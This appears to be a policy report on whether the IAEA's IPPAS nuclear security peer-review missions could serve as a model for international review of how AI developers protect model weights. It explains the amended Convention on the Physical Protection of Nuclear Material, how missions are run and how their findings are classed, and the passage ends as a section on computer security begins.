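# IAEA nuclear security advisory missions as a model for international review of AI developers' security

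## What are the IAEA's nuclear security missions, and why compare them with AI developers?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental nuclear organisation in Vienna. Since 1996 it has sent small teams of foreign experts to states that ask for a review of how they guard nuclear material and sites. The programme is called the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). "Physical protection" means measures that prevent, detect, delay and respond to theft or sabotage, from fences and guards to staff vetting. An IPPAS mission ends in a confidential report, and the host state decides what to do about it.

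Companies that train the most capable AI models need to protect the model weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A theft from a developer in one country could harm people in another, so a government may want some assurance about how foreign developers protect their weights. States already let foreigners examine comparably sensitive arrangements through IPPAS, which makes it a natural precedent for international review of AI developers' security.

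### Safeguards and nuclear security

The IAEA does two kinds of work that are easy to confuse. The better known is safeguards, which uses accounting and inspection under binding agreements to check that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. Non-nuclear-armed parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude such an agreement with the IAEA, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. By its own count, the IAEA performed more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations in 2024. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

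Safeguards findings can become public, and they can have consequences. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* reports that the IAEA has concluded for four years running that all declared nuclear material in the United Arab Emirates remained in peaceful use. The IAEA's Statute directs the agency to notify the UN Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how inspectors found a violation by Iran, the IAEA reported it to the Council, and economic sanctions followed. The IAEA itself has no authority to punish violations. Even a binding agreement does not guarantee inspectors entry. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), the agency had still not been able to inspect Iranian facilities affected by the war of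 June 2025 a year later.

The IAEA's other kind of work is nuclear security, meaning protection against people who would steal nuclear material or sabotage a site. The IAEA only assists with this. Its member states asserted in a 2024 General Conference resolution, *Nuclear Security*, that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State". The IAEA's report on its security work to June 2025 repeats this and describes the agency's role as helping "upon request". Iran restated the principle to the agency's Board of Governors in September 2026 (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026).

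Safeguards are meant to catch cheating by the state itself, so inspectors need a right of access that does not depend on the state's continued goodwill. In nuclear security, the state is responsible for protecting against thieves and saboteurs. It has its own reasons to want that protection to work, but it also has good reason to keep the details from outsiders, because a list of weak points would help anyone planning theft or sabotage.

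Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" draw on the IAEA's safeguards role. Wasil describes the usual version as an institution that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of advanced AI. In some versions, it would track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil counts OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the public figures drawn to the idea. Wasil's essay does not discuss the security missions, and it uses "nuclear security" to mean preventing proliferation, which the IAEA classes under safeguards.

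The difference between safeguards and IPPAS applies fairly directly to AI. A body modelled on safeguards would check whether anyone is training a model that an agreement forbids. One modelled on IPPAS would assess whether someone could steal a model that the developer is allowed to train. States could want these security reviews without having agreed on which models to forbid or how to check for them.

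### How IPPAS began

Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant (2016), in *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews*, trace the service to the many cases of illicit nuclear trafficking in the early 1990s, after which governments took the protection of nuclear material more seriously. They name no single case as the trigger. According to the IAEA's own history, *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, the agency's Board of Governors identified the need for a voluntary advisory service in 1995, and the first teams went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996.

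From the start, the teams used two benchmarks: an international convention on physical protection, which states later amended, and a set of non-binding IAEA recommendations known as INFCIRC/225. According to Nilsson and her co-authors, the missions first gave priority to material that could contribute to weapons proliferation, and later also to the sabotage of facilities. A 2007 mission to Ghana was the first to cover radioactive sources of the kind that hospitals and industry use. A 2011 mission to the United Kingdom was the first to review computer security, which the IAEA made a standard module in 2012.

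By September 2023 the IAEA had completed 100 missions in 60 states. The 112th, in the autumn of 2026, was the first to Pakistan. Safeguards staff complete roughly as many field verifications in two weeks. A mission and a verification are not equivalent, since one mission occupies a whole team for about two weeks, but the gap gives a fair idea of how infrequent the missions are.

### Peer review, audit and inspection

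An IPPAS mission is a peer review. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), its handbook for teams and hosts, states that a mission is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". Peer reviews, inspections and audits differ in who starts them, what they measure against, who sees the result and what happens after a failure. The audit column below describes ordinary commercial and regulatory practice, which varies.

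| | Peer review (IPPAS mission) | Audit (common practice) | Inspection (IAEA safeguards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The host state, by formal request | The organisation itself, or a customer or regulator that demands one | The IAEA, under an agreement already in force |
| Standard | The amended convention, IAEA guidance and the reviewers' own experience | A fixed set of criteria | The state's safeguards agreement and its declarations |
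| Who sees the result | The host state and IAEA staff who need to know; others only with the host's permission | Whoever ordered the audit, and often outsiders in the form of a certificate | The IAEA and its member states, with some conclusions made public |
| What follows from failure | Advice, which the host may decline | Corrections, or the loss of a certificate | Possible referral to the UN Security Council |

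States also carry out their own inspections. The national nuclear security regulator, or "competent authority", can enter a plant and enforce the terms of its licence. IPPAS teams have recorded a regulator's use of resident inspectors at power reactors as a good practice. An IPPAS mission supplements this national system, and a large part of the mission's job is to review it.

Peer review and audit are less distinct than the handbook's wording suggests. Under the IAEA's Guidelines, a team "can and should be judgmental", and it compares the host's practice with treaty obligations as well as with advice. Nilsson and colleagues note that every review item is linked to a specific article or obligation in the IAEA's top-tier security documents. A mission differs from an audit in that the team accepts different national ways of reaching the same end and reports findings without a pass mark.

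A mission team reviews how the host evaluates the effectiveness of a site's protection, but does not test whether that protection would work. The Guidelines warn that a team may have neither the time nor the access to judge effectiveness itself. Hosts may withhold information needed for that judgment, such as how long barriers delay an intruder, or the "design basis threat", the state's description of the adversary that a site must be able to defeat.

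Outsiders can easily mistake a mission's limited review for a broader endorsement, as coverage of the Pakistan mission shows. Seven people spent 12 days in the country, from 28 September to 9 October 2026. They reviewed laws and regulations and visited one site, a civil power plant in Karachi that closed in 2021 and is being decommissioned. The IAEA then called Pakistan's regime "robust" and "appropriately implemented at the facility visited". The headline of Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026) presented this as a verdict on the country's arsenal, which the mission did not review. The agency's praise may be deserved, but it is based on one site and on what the host chose to disclose.

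### Model weights and the concern about theft

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The final values, called weights, hold the model's core capabilities. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for a study of how to protect weights. It focused on them rather than on training data or source code largely because of cost. Published estimates put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Newer models have long since overtaken these, but the argument depends on the ratio of training costs to running costs. A thief who copies the weights avoids the expense of training and doesn't need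 the data or research behind it.

The thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout the numbers fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks an attacker might infer it from them anyway. Once the model runs on someone else's machines, the developer cannot monitor how people use it, refuse dangerous requests or get the weights back. By 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. These leaks are good evidence that a release cannot be undone, but they reveal little about how a developer would fare against a determined intelligence service.

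Looking ahead, RAND worries most about the second threat. Commercial security teams seldom plan for a high-priority operation by a foreign state, yet a model with national security significance could attract one. The weights of a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed than a design that someone can memorise. It also helps the defender that most people who use the weights in their work do not need to read them in full. However, customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. None of this applies to a model that its developer has already published for anyone to download.

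RAND also gives a reason for outside review. Developers write their own threat models and security plans, and they cannot responsibly publish all the details. But if one security team has an odd view of the danger, people far outside the company may suffer the consequences. This reason supports outside review in general, which a national regulator could provide.

One reason for using foreign reviewers is that a government can impose strict rules on its own developers and still be endangered by a theft from a careless one abroad, much as nuclear material stolen in one country can end up in a weapon in another. Agreements to limit AI development would add a second reason. Wasil discusses proposals to confine the most advanced research to one secure international facility, and stresses that states would need ways to verify that others comply. He does not discuss theft, but it would also undermine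 such an agreement, because a state could steal the forbidden capability without breaking any promise about training, or without having joined the agreement at all.

It is unclear how strongly governments feel this need. IPPAS followed a series of trafficking cases, and Wasil observes that the IAEA itself grew out of a shared view of the danger after the atomic bombings of the Second World War. In 2024, he found that experts still disagreed about whether, when and how the most serious threats from AI would arise. Another difficulty, mostly absent in the nuclear case, is that the government most eager for assurance about a foreign developer's security may be among the most likely to steal from that developer.

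### Four features

Whether IPPAS could serve as a model depends on four of its features, any one of which might fail to transfer.

The first is invitation. A mission begins only after a formal request from the government concerned, which then agrees the scope with the IAEA. In the nuclear field, the government usually regulates the site closely, and the IAEA asks in its Guidelines that the government help ensure the operator's full cooperation. With AI, the government would be inviting reviewers into a private company, and would need either the company's consent or a law requiring access.

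Mission reports are confidential. The IAEA gives the host one copy, keeps another under restricted access, and shares nothing without the host's express permission. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, describes the reports on the United Kingdom as highly confidential and addressed to the government. Confidentiality makes candour possible, but it also means that a foreign government seeking assurance may learn little more than that a mission took place.

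The experts on a mission come from other member states. They are chosen partly so that the team includes several national approaches, and the host must approve each of them. The team in Pakistan had a Moroccan leader, experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia, and two IAEA staff. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, lends staff to missions abroad partly so that Britain can compare itself with other countries. In AI, many of the people with comparable knowledge work for competitors of the developer under review.

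Last, the missions have no legal authority to compel access, order changes or impose penalties. The IAEA "strongly encourages" hosts to carry out the recommendations but leaves the decision to them. A state can accept a team, receive a list of serious weaknesses and fix none of them, and if it withholds the report, other governments may never find out.

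## What does the amended Convention require, and who checks?

IPPAS teams assess a host state partly against the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (Nilsson, 2025) calls the Convention and its 2005 Amendment a centrepiece of international nuclear security law. Nilsson ran the IAEA's nuclear security office when states adopted the Amendment.

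States agreed on the Convention's original text in October 1979, and it came into force in 1987. It dealt mainly with nuclear material moving between countries. Parties had to protect these shipments at set levels, and could not allow an export without assurances that the material would be protected in transit. They also had to make the theft of nuclear material a crime. The protection levels applied only to international shipments, so a state could keep plutonium in a badly guarded store at home without breaching them.

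### Why the Amendment took nearly 11 years

The parties adopted the Amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005, according to the IAEA's official circular, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). The Amendment extended the duty of protection to nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to nuclear facilities. It also added sabotage to the acts the Convention covers, defining it as a deliberate act, directed against nuclear material or a facility, that could endanger people or the environment through radiation.

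The Amendment was agreed in 2005, but under Article 20 it would bind no one until thirty days after two-thirds of the parties had ratified it. Each government had to ratify through its own procedures. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2024) lists ratifications by Bulgaria in March 2006, China in 2009, Canada in December 2013 and Cameroon in April 2016. The number needed for two-thirds also rose as states joined the original Convention without accepting the Amendment.

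Nicaragua became the 102nd state to accept the Amendment on 8 April 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*. Its acceptance met the two-thirds threshold for entry into force, which implies the Convention had 152 or 153 parties by then. The Amendment came into force on 8 May. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said it had taken "nearly 11 years to get here".

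By 15 May 2025 the Convention had 165 parties, of which 138 had joined the Amendment, according to an IAEA submission to the UN Secretary-General. The other 27 had only the older, narrower duties. Some states with large nuclear programmes joined late, including Brazil, which ratified the Amendment in March 2022. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) states that Liberia and Mongolia ratified between July 2024 and June 2025, and that the agency met parliamentarians from the Gambia and Zambia to identify possible obstacles to joining. A shortage of legal drafters is probably one obstacle for smaller states, since the IAEA commented on draft or existing nuclear laws for 15 countries in 2024.

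### What the parties must do

The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019) reproduces the amended treaty, whose core is a new Article 2A. Each party must set up and maintain an "appropriate physical protection regime" with four aims: to protect nuclear material against theft; to quickly find and, where appropriate, recover missing material; to protect material and facilities against sabotage; and to limit the radiological harm if sabotage succeeds. To do this, it must pass laws, designate a competent authority to implement them, and take any other appropriate measures needed for protection.

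Article 2A then lists twelve Fundamental Principles (A to L). The first five assign responsibility. Each state is entirely responsible for protection within its borders (A), and a state that ships material abroad remains responsible until it properly transfers that responsibility to another state (B). The state needs a legal framework with licensing, inspection and "effective sanctions" (C). Its competent authority should have enough power, money and skilled staff, and should be effectively independent of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (D). The licence holder, such as a plant operator or shipper, should have prime responsibility for carrying out protection (E).

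Three principles concern the design of protection. The state should base protection on a current evaluation of the threat (G). It should grade its requirements, with the strictest for the material and facilities that thieves or saboteurs could use to do the most harm (H). An intruder should have to get past several layers of defence, which include people and procedures as well as walls (I).

The remaining four principles concern the organisations that carry out protection. These organisations should give due priority to security culture, the shared habits and attitudes that make staff take security seriously (F). They should run quality assurance programmes to give confidence that protection meets the requirements (J), and prepare and practise contingency plans for theft and sabotage (K). The state should set rules for keeping secret any information whose disclosure would weaken protection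 (L).

Although these principles are part of a treaty, they bind parties only loosely. Parties must apply them only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and the text mostly uses "should" rather than the binding "shall". A party may also exclude material from the regime if it reasonably decides that the type, the quantity and the threat do not justify including it. Such material should still get what the treaty calls prudent management.

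Parties also owe duties to one another. Under Article 5, a state that suffers a theft of nuclear material, or learns of a credible threat of one, must take appropriate steps to inform other states that seem to be concerned as soon as possible, and the IAEA "where appropriate". When a state asks for help in recovering stolen material, the others must give it "to the maximum feasible extent", within their own laws. After sabotage likely to spread radiation abroad, the state where it happened must take steps to warn the states likely to be affected. Each party must also make theft, smuggling and sabotage crimes, and must either extradite a suspect found on its territory or pass the case to its own prosecutors.

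The Convention's requirements on seeking advice about protection are weaker. Parties "shall" consult one another, as appropriate, about protecting international shipments. A party "may" seek guidance on domestic protection from other states, directly or through the IAEA. An IPPAS mission fits this provision well, but the Convention does not oblige a state to invite one.

A party also does not have to tell others how it protects its sites. Article 6 lets it withhold information that its own law forbids it to share, or whose release would endanger its security or the protection of its material and facilities. The original text published by the IAEA already contained this rule for material, and the Amendment extended it to facilities. The Amendment also added a rule that a state needs another party's consent to pass on information it received from that party in confidence.

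### The military exclusion

The treaty's largest gap is a deliberate exclusion in Article 2, which exempts nuclear material "used or retained for military purposes" and any nuclear facility that contains such material. On a plain reading, the treaty does not apply at all to a building that holds both civil and military material. Article 2 also leaves the conduct of armed forces during armed conflict to the law of war.

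In the preamble, the parties state their understanding that military material receives stringent protection and will continue to. They accept responsibility for that protection, but the Convention does not require them to demonstrate it to anyone or apply the twelve principles to it. A nuclear-armed state can therefore fully comply with the Convention while other states learn nothing about how it guards its weapons material.

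### How general duties become benchmarks

The duty to provide "appropriate" protection is too general to give a reviewer much to check. The detail comes from INFCIRC/225/Rev.5, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, also published as No. 13 in its Nuclear Security Series. The IAEA's mission Guidelines describe the four tiers of that series. "Fundamentals" state what a national regime is for and what it must contain. "Recommendations", which include INFCIRC/225/Rev.5, set out measures that states should take. "Implementing Guides" explain how states could carry out the recommendations, and "Technical Guidance" covers specific subjects in more depth.

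The Convention's preamble mentions this non-binding guidance, recognising that international recommendations change from time to time and can show what effective protection currently looks like. The binding text therefore stays general, and the guidance can change without a new treaty.

Principle G shows how a reviewer can check a general duty. It calls for protection based on a current evaluation of the threat. In practice, many states write a design basis threat, which Nilsson notes is normally a national task involving several public bodies. A reviewer can ask whether the state has such a document, who contributed to it and when it was last updated. The mission Guidelines also have separate sections on several other principles, such as defence in depth and security culture.

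Annex II of the Convention applies the graded approach by sorting nuclear material into three categories, of which Category I needs the strongest protection. Plutonium that has not been irradiated in a reactor belongs in Category I if there is at least 2 kg of it. Highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium in which at least 20% is the isotope uranium-235, belongs there if it contains at least 5 kg of that isotope. Six kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% contain 5.4 kg of uranium-235 and belong in Category I, while six kilograms enriched to 20% contain 1.2 kg and belong in Category II. At 20% enrichment, it would take 25 kg of uranium to reach Category I.

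Annex I then attaches protective measures to each category. The table gives those for material in storage during an international shipment.

| Category | Unirradiated plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Protection in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | As for Category II, plus entry only for people whose trustworthiness has been established, and guards in close contact with response forces |
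| II | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few, controlled entrances |
| III | Over 15 g, up to 500 g | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg | An area with controlled access |

A material's category depends on its type and radiation level as well as its amount. Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% never reaches Category I, however much a site holds. Some fuel that was in Category I or II before it went into a reactor may drop one category while it gives off more than 1 gray per hour at one metre. A thief who handled such fuel without shielding could receive a fatal dose within hours.

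The treaty makes these measures binding only for international transport. When the same plutonium is in domestic storage, a party has the general duty in Principle H, and INFCIRC/225/Rev.5 recommends measures for each category of material in use and storage. So for most of the material that an IPPAS team reviews, the treaty requires graded protection, but the specific measures are recommendations.

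### Who checks

No international body verifies that parties comply. As the Convention's depositary, the IAEA's Director General receives ratifications, circulates documents and convenes conferences, but he has no right under the Convention to inspect anything.

Article 14 is the closest the Convention comes to routine reporting. Each party must inform the depositary of the laws and regulations that give effect to the Convention, and the depositary passes this information to the other parties. Other governments can learn whether a state has a law on physical protection, but not whether its guards are on duty or its alarms work. Some parties have apparently been slow to report, since in September 2024 the IAEA's General Conference reminded all parties to send in their laws "without further delay".

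One party can challenge another's conduct under Article 17, first through negotiation and then through arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state may opt out of both arbitration and the Court when it joins. Even where the procedure applies, the complaining state would need evidence of weak protection, and Article 6 allows the other state to withhold it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, argued that executive orders had attacked the independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and had directed a wholesale revision of the commission's rules, including those on security, to lower "barriers" to nuclear energy (NTI 2025). The United States is a party to the Amendment, so Principle D's call for a regulator independent of nuclear promotion applies to it. The US government would presumably reject NTI's account, but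 no international body is responsible for raising or deciding the question of whether the orders are compatible with the principle.

Governments have accepted somewhat more scrutiny over nuclear safety, which deals with accidents rather than attacks. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to report on their own performance and attend meetings where they review one another's reports, though these meetings cannot punish anyone either. The Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026) records that the tenth review meeting took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. The physical protection Convention has annual technical meetings where states share experience. In November 2024, 95 people from 59 parties attended, so well over half of the parties sent nobody.

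### The conferences of 2022 and 2027

The Amendment did add one formal review. Article 16 required the depositary to convene a conference five years after the Amendment came into force, to review how states were implementing the Convention and whether the text was still adequate "in the light of the then prevailing situation". The five years ended in May 2021, and the parties met in 2022. They produced an Outcome Document and left the treaty's wording unchanged. The General Conference later asked the IAEA's staff to take that document into account, in line with states' legal obligations, when convening a follow-on conference.

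Later conferences take place only if a majority of the parties ask for one and at least five years have passed since the last one. The second will take place in Vienna in April 2027, and the IAEA had begun preparing for it by mid-2025. It has the same task as the first. The parties could use it to discuss how well the treaty is working overall, but Article 16 does not provide for judging individual countries.

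The parties may discuss AI when they review whether the text is still adequate. Nilsson considers whether AI tools could help intruders estimate how long a site's barriers would delay them, or get past access controls with false biometric data. She wants regulators and operators to include such risks in their threat assessments. Principle G already calls for a current evaluation of the threat. This general wording is an advantage because it lets a state respond to these dangers without waiting for another amendment, and the last one took a long time.

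The IAEA is meanwhile revising the more detailed guidance, including all four top-tier documents in its Nuclear Security Series. It held two expert meetings in Vienna in April and May 2025 on a new version of one of these, INFCIRC/225. A committee of national representatives, the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, approves drafts before they go to member states for comment, and again before publication. WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025), a summary from the World Nuclear Transport Institute, says that 74 people from 49 countries attended one of the committee's meetings. This participation is wide enough to give the guidance some authority, although far fewer countries took part than have joined the Convention. Mission teams will have a new benchmark once the new version is published, since it does not need to be ratified by national parliaments.

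### A weak treaty or a shared standard?

There is a good case for calling the amended Convention weak. Its central duty is to do what is "appropriate", and each state decides what that means. A state can neglect its sites and remain in good standing if it submits a well-drafted law and attends the conferences. The Convention also excludes military material, some of which would be the most dangerous to lose. It gives one government little basis for confidence in another's security beyond a signature and some legislation.

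Defenders of the amended Convention can reply that it gives peer reviewers a standard to measure against. If a visiting expert objects to a regulator's dependence on the energy ministry, the host could easily dismiss the objection as a preference for the system back home. Principle D lets the expert point to a commitment that the host itself accepted.

The history of IPPAS suggests that the standard used in peer review need not be binding. By November 2014 the IAEA had carried out 63 missions in 40 countries, including 15 follow-up visits. The Amendment was not yet in force, and the binding protection levels covered only international transport. But teams had reviewed power plants and national regulators for nearly two decades, relying on earlier versions of the recommendations and on an Amendment that many hosts had not ratified. Peer review evidently needs a text that both sides accept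 as a fair standard, and for most of that period non-binding guidance was enough for domestic sites.

The treaty mainly helps by keeping commitments in place after leaders lose interest. At the Nuclear Security Summits, a series of leaders' meetings that ended in 2016, groups of countries made voluntary pledges, which the IAEA published as 11 circulars. Most of those are now dormant, according to NTI, and only one, on insider threats, had attracted new countries in five years. The Amendment has kept gaining parties, and a state must give 180 days' notice to leave the Convention, though membership does not prove that a state guards its material well. AI developers' security has no comparable treaty, but the early missions suggest that a review body could start without one if states first agreed on written guidance.

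## How does a mission run, from invitation to final report?

Host governments and visiting experts both work from a handbook, the IPPAS Guidelines, which the IAEA first issued in 1999 and replaced with a new edition in November 2014. The 2014 edition appears to be current, since the IAEA still offers it in its online catalogue with no mention of a successor and referred interested states to it in a 2023 brochure. *IPPAS Missions* adds a practitioner's account by Bayer, who works for Australia's safeguards office and has been a team member, a team leader and the organiser of missions to Australia.

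### Request and preparation

A state can begin by asking the IAEA for a briefing or a workshop. If it decides to go ahead, it sends a short letter to the agency's Division of Nuclear Security, either through its diplomatic mission to the IAEA or with a copy to that mission. The Guidelines include a draft letter in which the government asks for a mission "at the earliest opportunity" and names one person to make the arrangements. The request has to come from the appropriate level of government, so a plant operator cannot invite a team by itself.

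The IAEA then appoints a "technical officer", a staff member who coordinates the preparations and later travels with the team. With the host's consent, it also chooses a team leader from a member state. Three to four months before the mission, the two meet the host's officials in their country. They settle the scope, the sites to visit, the people to interview, the team's make-up and the rules for handling notes, so before the other experts arrive, the host has agreed to nearly everything they will see.

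According to the Guidelines, the process usually takes nine to twelve months from formal request to final report. The stages listed in the IAEA's brochure add up to eight to sixteen months: three to six from the request to the preparatory meeting, four to eight from there to the mission, and one or two more for the final report. Bayer estimates that the job takes the host's organiser one to three years.

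The host spends much of that time preparing an "advance information package". It describes the host's laws and regulations, the duties of each public body, the licensing procedure and the regulator's inspection and enforcement practice, along with publicly available information about the sites. The team should receive it at least a month before the mission, in English, the working language of all missions. The host doesn't share sensitive documents until the team arrives. The IAEA also encourages hosts to assess themselves beforehand, using the sample questions in the Guidelines.

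This preparation can be useful in itself. Before its first mission, in 2013, Australia had never put together a full account of how it carried out nuclear security, and several agencies had to contribute to one. Bayer found the exercise "very instructive". He adds that many of the bodies involved in a mission, which can include coast guards and intelligence agencies, may know little about the IAEA or the treaties.

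### The modules

The host chooses what the team will review from five modules.

- Module 1 covers the national regime: laws, the competent authority's role, licensing, threat assessment and plans for responding to an attack. The IAEA recommends that states start here.
- Module 2 takes the team into a nuclear facility to review how the operator manages security and how it would detect, delay and respond to intruders.
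- Module 3 covers the transport of nuclear material.
- Module 4 covers radioactive sources and other radioactive material. It stands alone, so a state with no nuclear material can still ask for a mission.
- Module 5 covers information and computer security.

A state planning its first nuclear power plant might ask for Module 1 only, while one with reactors already running might want all five. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a 12-day mission to Bangladesh reviewed the national regime, facilities, transport and computer security, and that a 12-day follow-up mission to Switzerland covered all five modules. The Guidelines allow the length of a mission to vary with its scope, but a host that adds modules without adding days will get a shallower review of each. Bayer recalls that Australia limited its own scope to avoid overburdening the team.

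A sixth module would cover nuclear material accounting and control, the records and measurements an operator uses to track what material it holds and where. Safeguards inspectors use such records too, but in a security review they are useful mainly for detecting theft, especially by an employee who removes small amounts over time. A team tried the module out in Australia in November 2017, and Bayer lists it among the modules that missions use. But in 2023 the IAEA described it as "currently being developed" and counted only five modules as available, so it was not yet a standard part of the service. It is unclear whether it has become one since. A long trial would not be unusual, since teams reviewed radioactive sources for seven years before the IAEA formally added Module 4 in 2014.

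### Choosing the team

The IAEA's *Peer Review Service*, a summary sheet on the programme, gives the minimum team as a leader and three other experts. In practice, according to Bayer, teams have five to eight members, including the IAEA's coordinator. An inspector from Britain's nuclear regulator led the eight-member Bangladesh team, which also included experts from Australia, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States, and one IAEA staff member.

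The IAEA proposes experts whose skills match the chosen modules, such as nuclear law, response forces or computer security. It sends the host each expert's background and issues official invitations only after the host has confirmed the names. Requests for experts go through diplomatic channels, so the experts' governments know of the assignment. Each expert must set aside about three weeks.

Under the Guidelines, all team members count as equally trustworthy during the mission, so a host should not show a document to a British expert and hide it from a Russian one. The host will therefore probably show the team only what it is willing to show the member it trusts least, which gives it a strong reason to use its right of approval.

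The full team normally meets for the first time when the mission begins. Bayer notes that the leader may have to manage strangers, some of them more senior in their own organisations. He thinks a permanent professional team would give more consistent reviews but would lose the range of experience that experts from different states bring.

### Two weeks in the host country

A standard mission takes ten working days. Press reports of "12-day" missions include the weekend in the middle. The team gathers on a Sunday evening and delivers its draft report on the Friday morning of the second week. Bayer says the team spends the first four or five days listening to presentations, interviewing people and visiting sites, and the rest writing. He would like reports to leave out background already in the advance package, and he calls the workload intense, particularly for experts whose first language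 is not English.

The team gathers information from documents, interviews and direct observation. The IAEA considers the interviews "possibly the most important part" of a mission and warns against treating them as an interrogation. During site visits, if the host agrees, experts may watch staff use protection equipment, rehearse a contingency plan or carry out a regulatory inspection.

Many team members work as inspectors at home, where they check whether an operator is telling the truth. On a mission, Bayer explains, they should instead accept the host's information at face value. The Guidelines still expect them to use interviews to confirm or refute what they have observed, so they may well notice that a guard's routine departs from the written procedure, but they do not look for deception. This suits an advisory service, because a host that misleads its advisers mainly wastes its own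 effort. However, because the team does not test the host's honesty, another government should not treat a mission's findings as verification.

The team meets every working day to compare concerns and decide what it still needs to find out. Each expert writes technical notes on an assigned area, and the others review them. The team reaches its conclusions by consensus, according to an IAEA (2016) flyer on the service. Bayer says the arguments can be "robust". Experts read the same passage of IAEA guidance differently, and some become attached to the findings they drafted.

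### From draft to final report

The host comments on the text more than once. Late in the second week, the team discusses a working draft with its counterparts to correct misunderstandings and consider the wording "from a presentational standpoint". Bayer writes that the host usually has only 12 to 24 hours to review this draft. At the exit meeting on the last day, the team leader presents the findings, usually to senior officials, and hands over a revised draft.

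The host then has four weeks to send the IAEA a single set of comments. The technical officer uses them to complete the report, consulting the team leader, and sends it to the host through official channels about two months after the mission. The Guidelines require the host's agreement before the draft can include photographs, diagrams or drawings. The host has several chances to argue for softer language, but the Guidelines do not give it a veto over the findings.

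The public hears about the mission well before the report is final. The IAEA issued press releases about all its missions between July 2024 and June 2025, "subject to confidentiality requirements". During the mission, IAEA staff and the host's organiser agree on a joint media statement, and Bayer says this can be the most stressful part. Rediff published the IAEA's summary of the Pakistan mission the day after the team finished, when the host still had weeks to comment on the draft report.

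After that, the host decides what to do. It can ask the IAEA for help with training, legislation or equipment, and can invite a follow-up mission, ideally within three to five years. The follow-up team should include as many of the original experts as possible. The team asks what the host has changed, how the host evaluated the changes and which difficulties remain.

### The three kinds of finding

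A mission report can contain recommendations, suggestions and good practices. The IAEA defines each by its relation to particular texts, as set out in the table. The table's first two examples are invented to show the difference, and the third is a real finding that the IAEA has published without naming the country.

| Finding | What it must rest on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation: an improvement the host should make | The amended Convention, the security provisions of the IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources, or the top two tiers of IAEA guidance (Fundamentals and Recommendations) | Protect the computers that run a site's alarms against cyberattack, as INFCIRC/225/Rev.5 advises |
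| Suggestion: a useful addition or a better way of working | International good practice, or the lower two tiers of guidance (Implementing Guides and Technical Guidance) | Divide the site's network into security zones, in line with the IAEA's technical guide on computer security |
| Good practice: outstanding work that other states could copy | Performance beyond current international obligations and IAEA recommendations | Let data into and out of isolated networks only on dedicated memory sticks |

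Hosts rarely describe the recommendations they receive, but a few have done so in general terms. Elham Al Fares, who directs Kuwait's radiation protection department, told the IAEA that some recommendations from a 2023 mission concerned quality assurance and risk assessment. The team also pointed out that several government bodies had overlapping responsibilities, so it was unclear which was in charge.

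The IAEA intends recommendations for matters that could directly affect a state's nuclear security, and suggestions for those with an indirect effect. But the formal definitions depend on which text supports a finding, which is an imperfect guide to its seriousness. If a team found a dangerous weakness that the Convention and the top tiers of guidance did not cover, it would have to call its advice a suggestion. This is most likely to happen with new kinds of attack, which guidance takes time to address. Bayer believes some suggestions could deserve higher priority than some recommendations, and proposes that teams rank them.

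He also warns that comparing the number of findings between countries is "rather meaningless". The count depends on how many modules the host chose, how many sites the team visited and how open the host was. A candid government may therefore receive a longer list of faults than a secretive one with worse protection.

Good practices are the findings shared most widely. Since 2016 the IAEA has kept them in a database that officials designated by member states can consult. It held 532 entries from the 90 missions up to the end of 2019, or about six per mission.

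### What the computer security module examines

Module 5 is the most relevant to AI developers because model weights are files, which a thief would probably try to copy over a network or with an employee's help.

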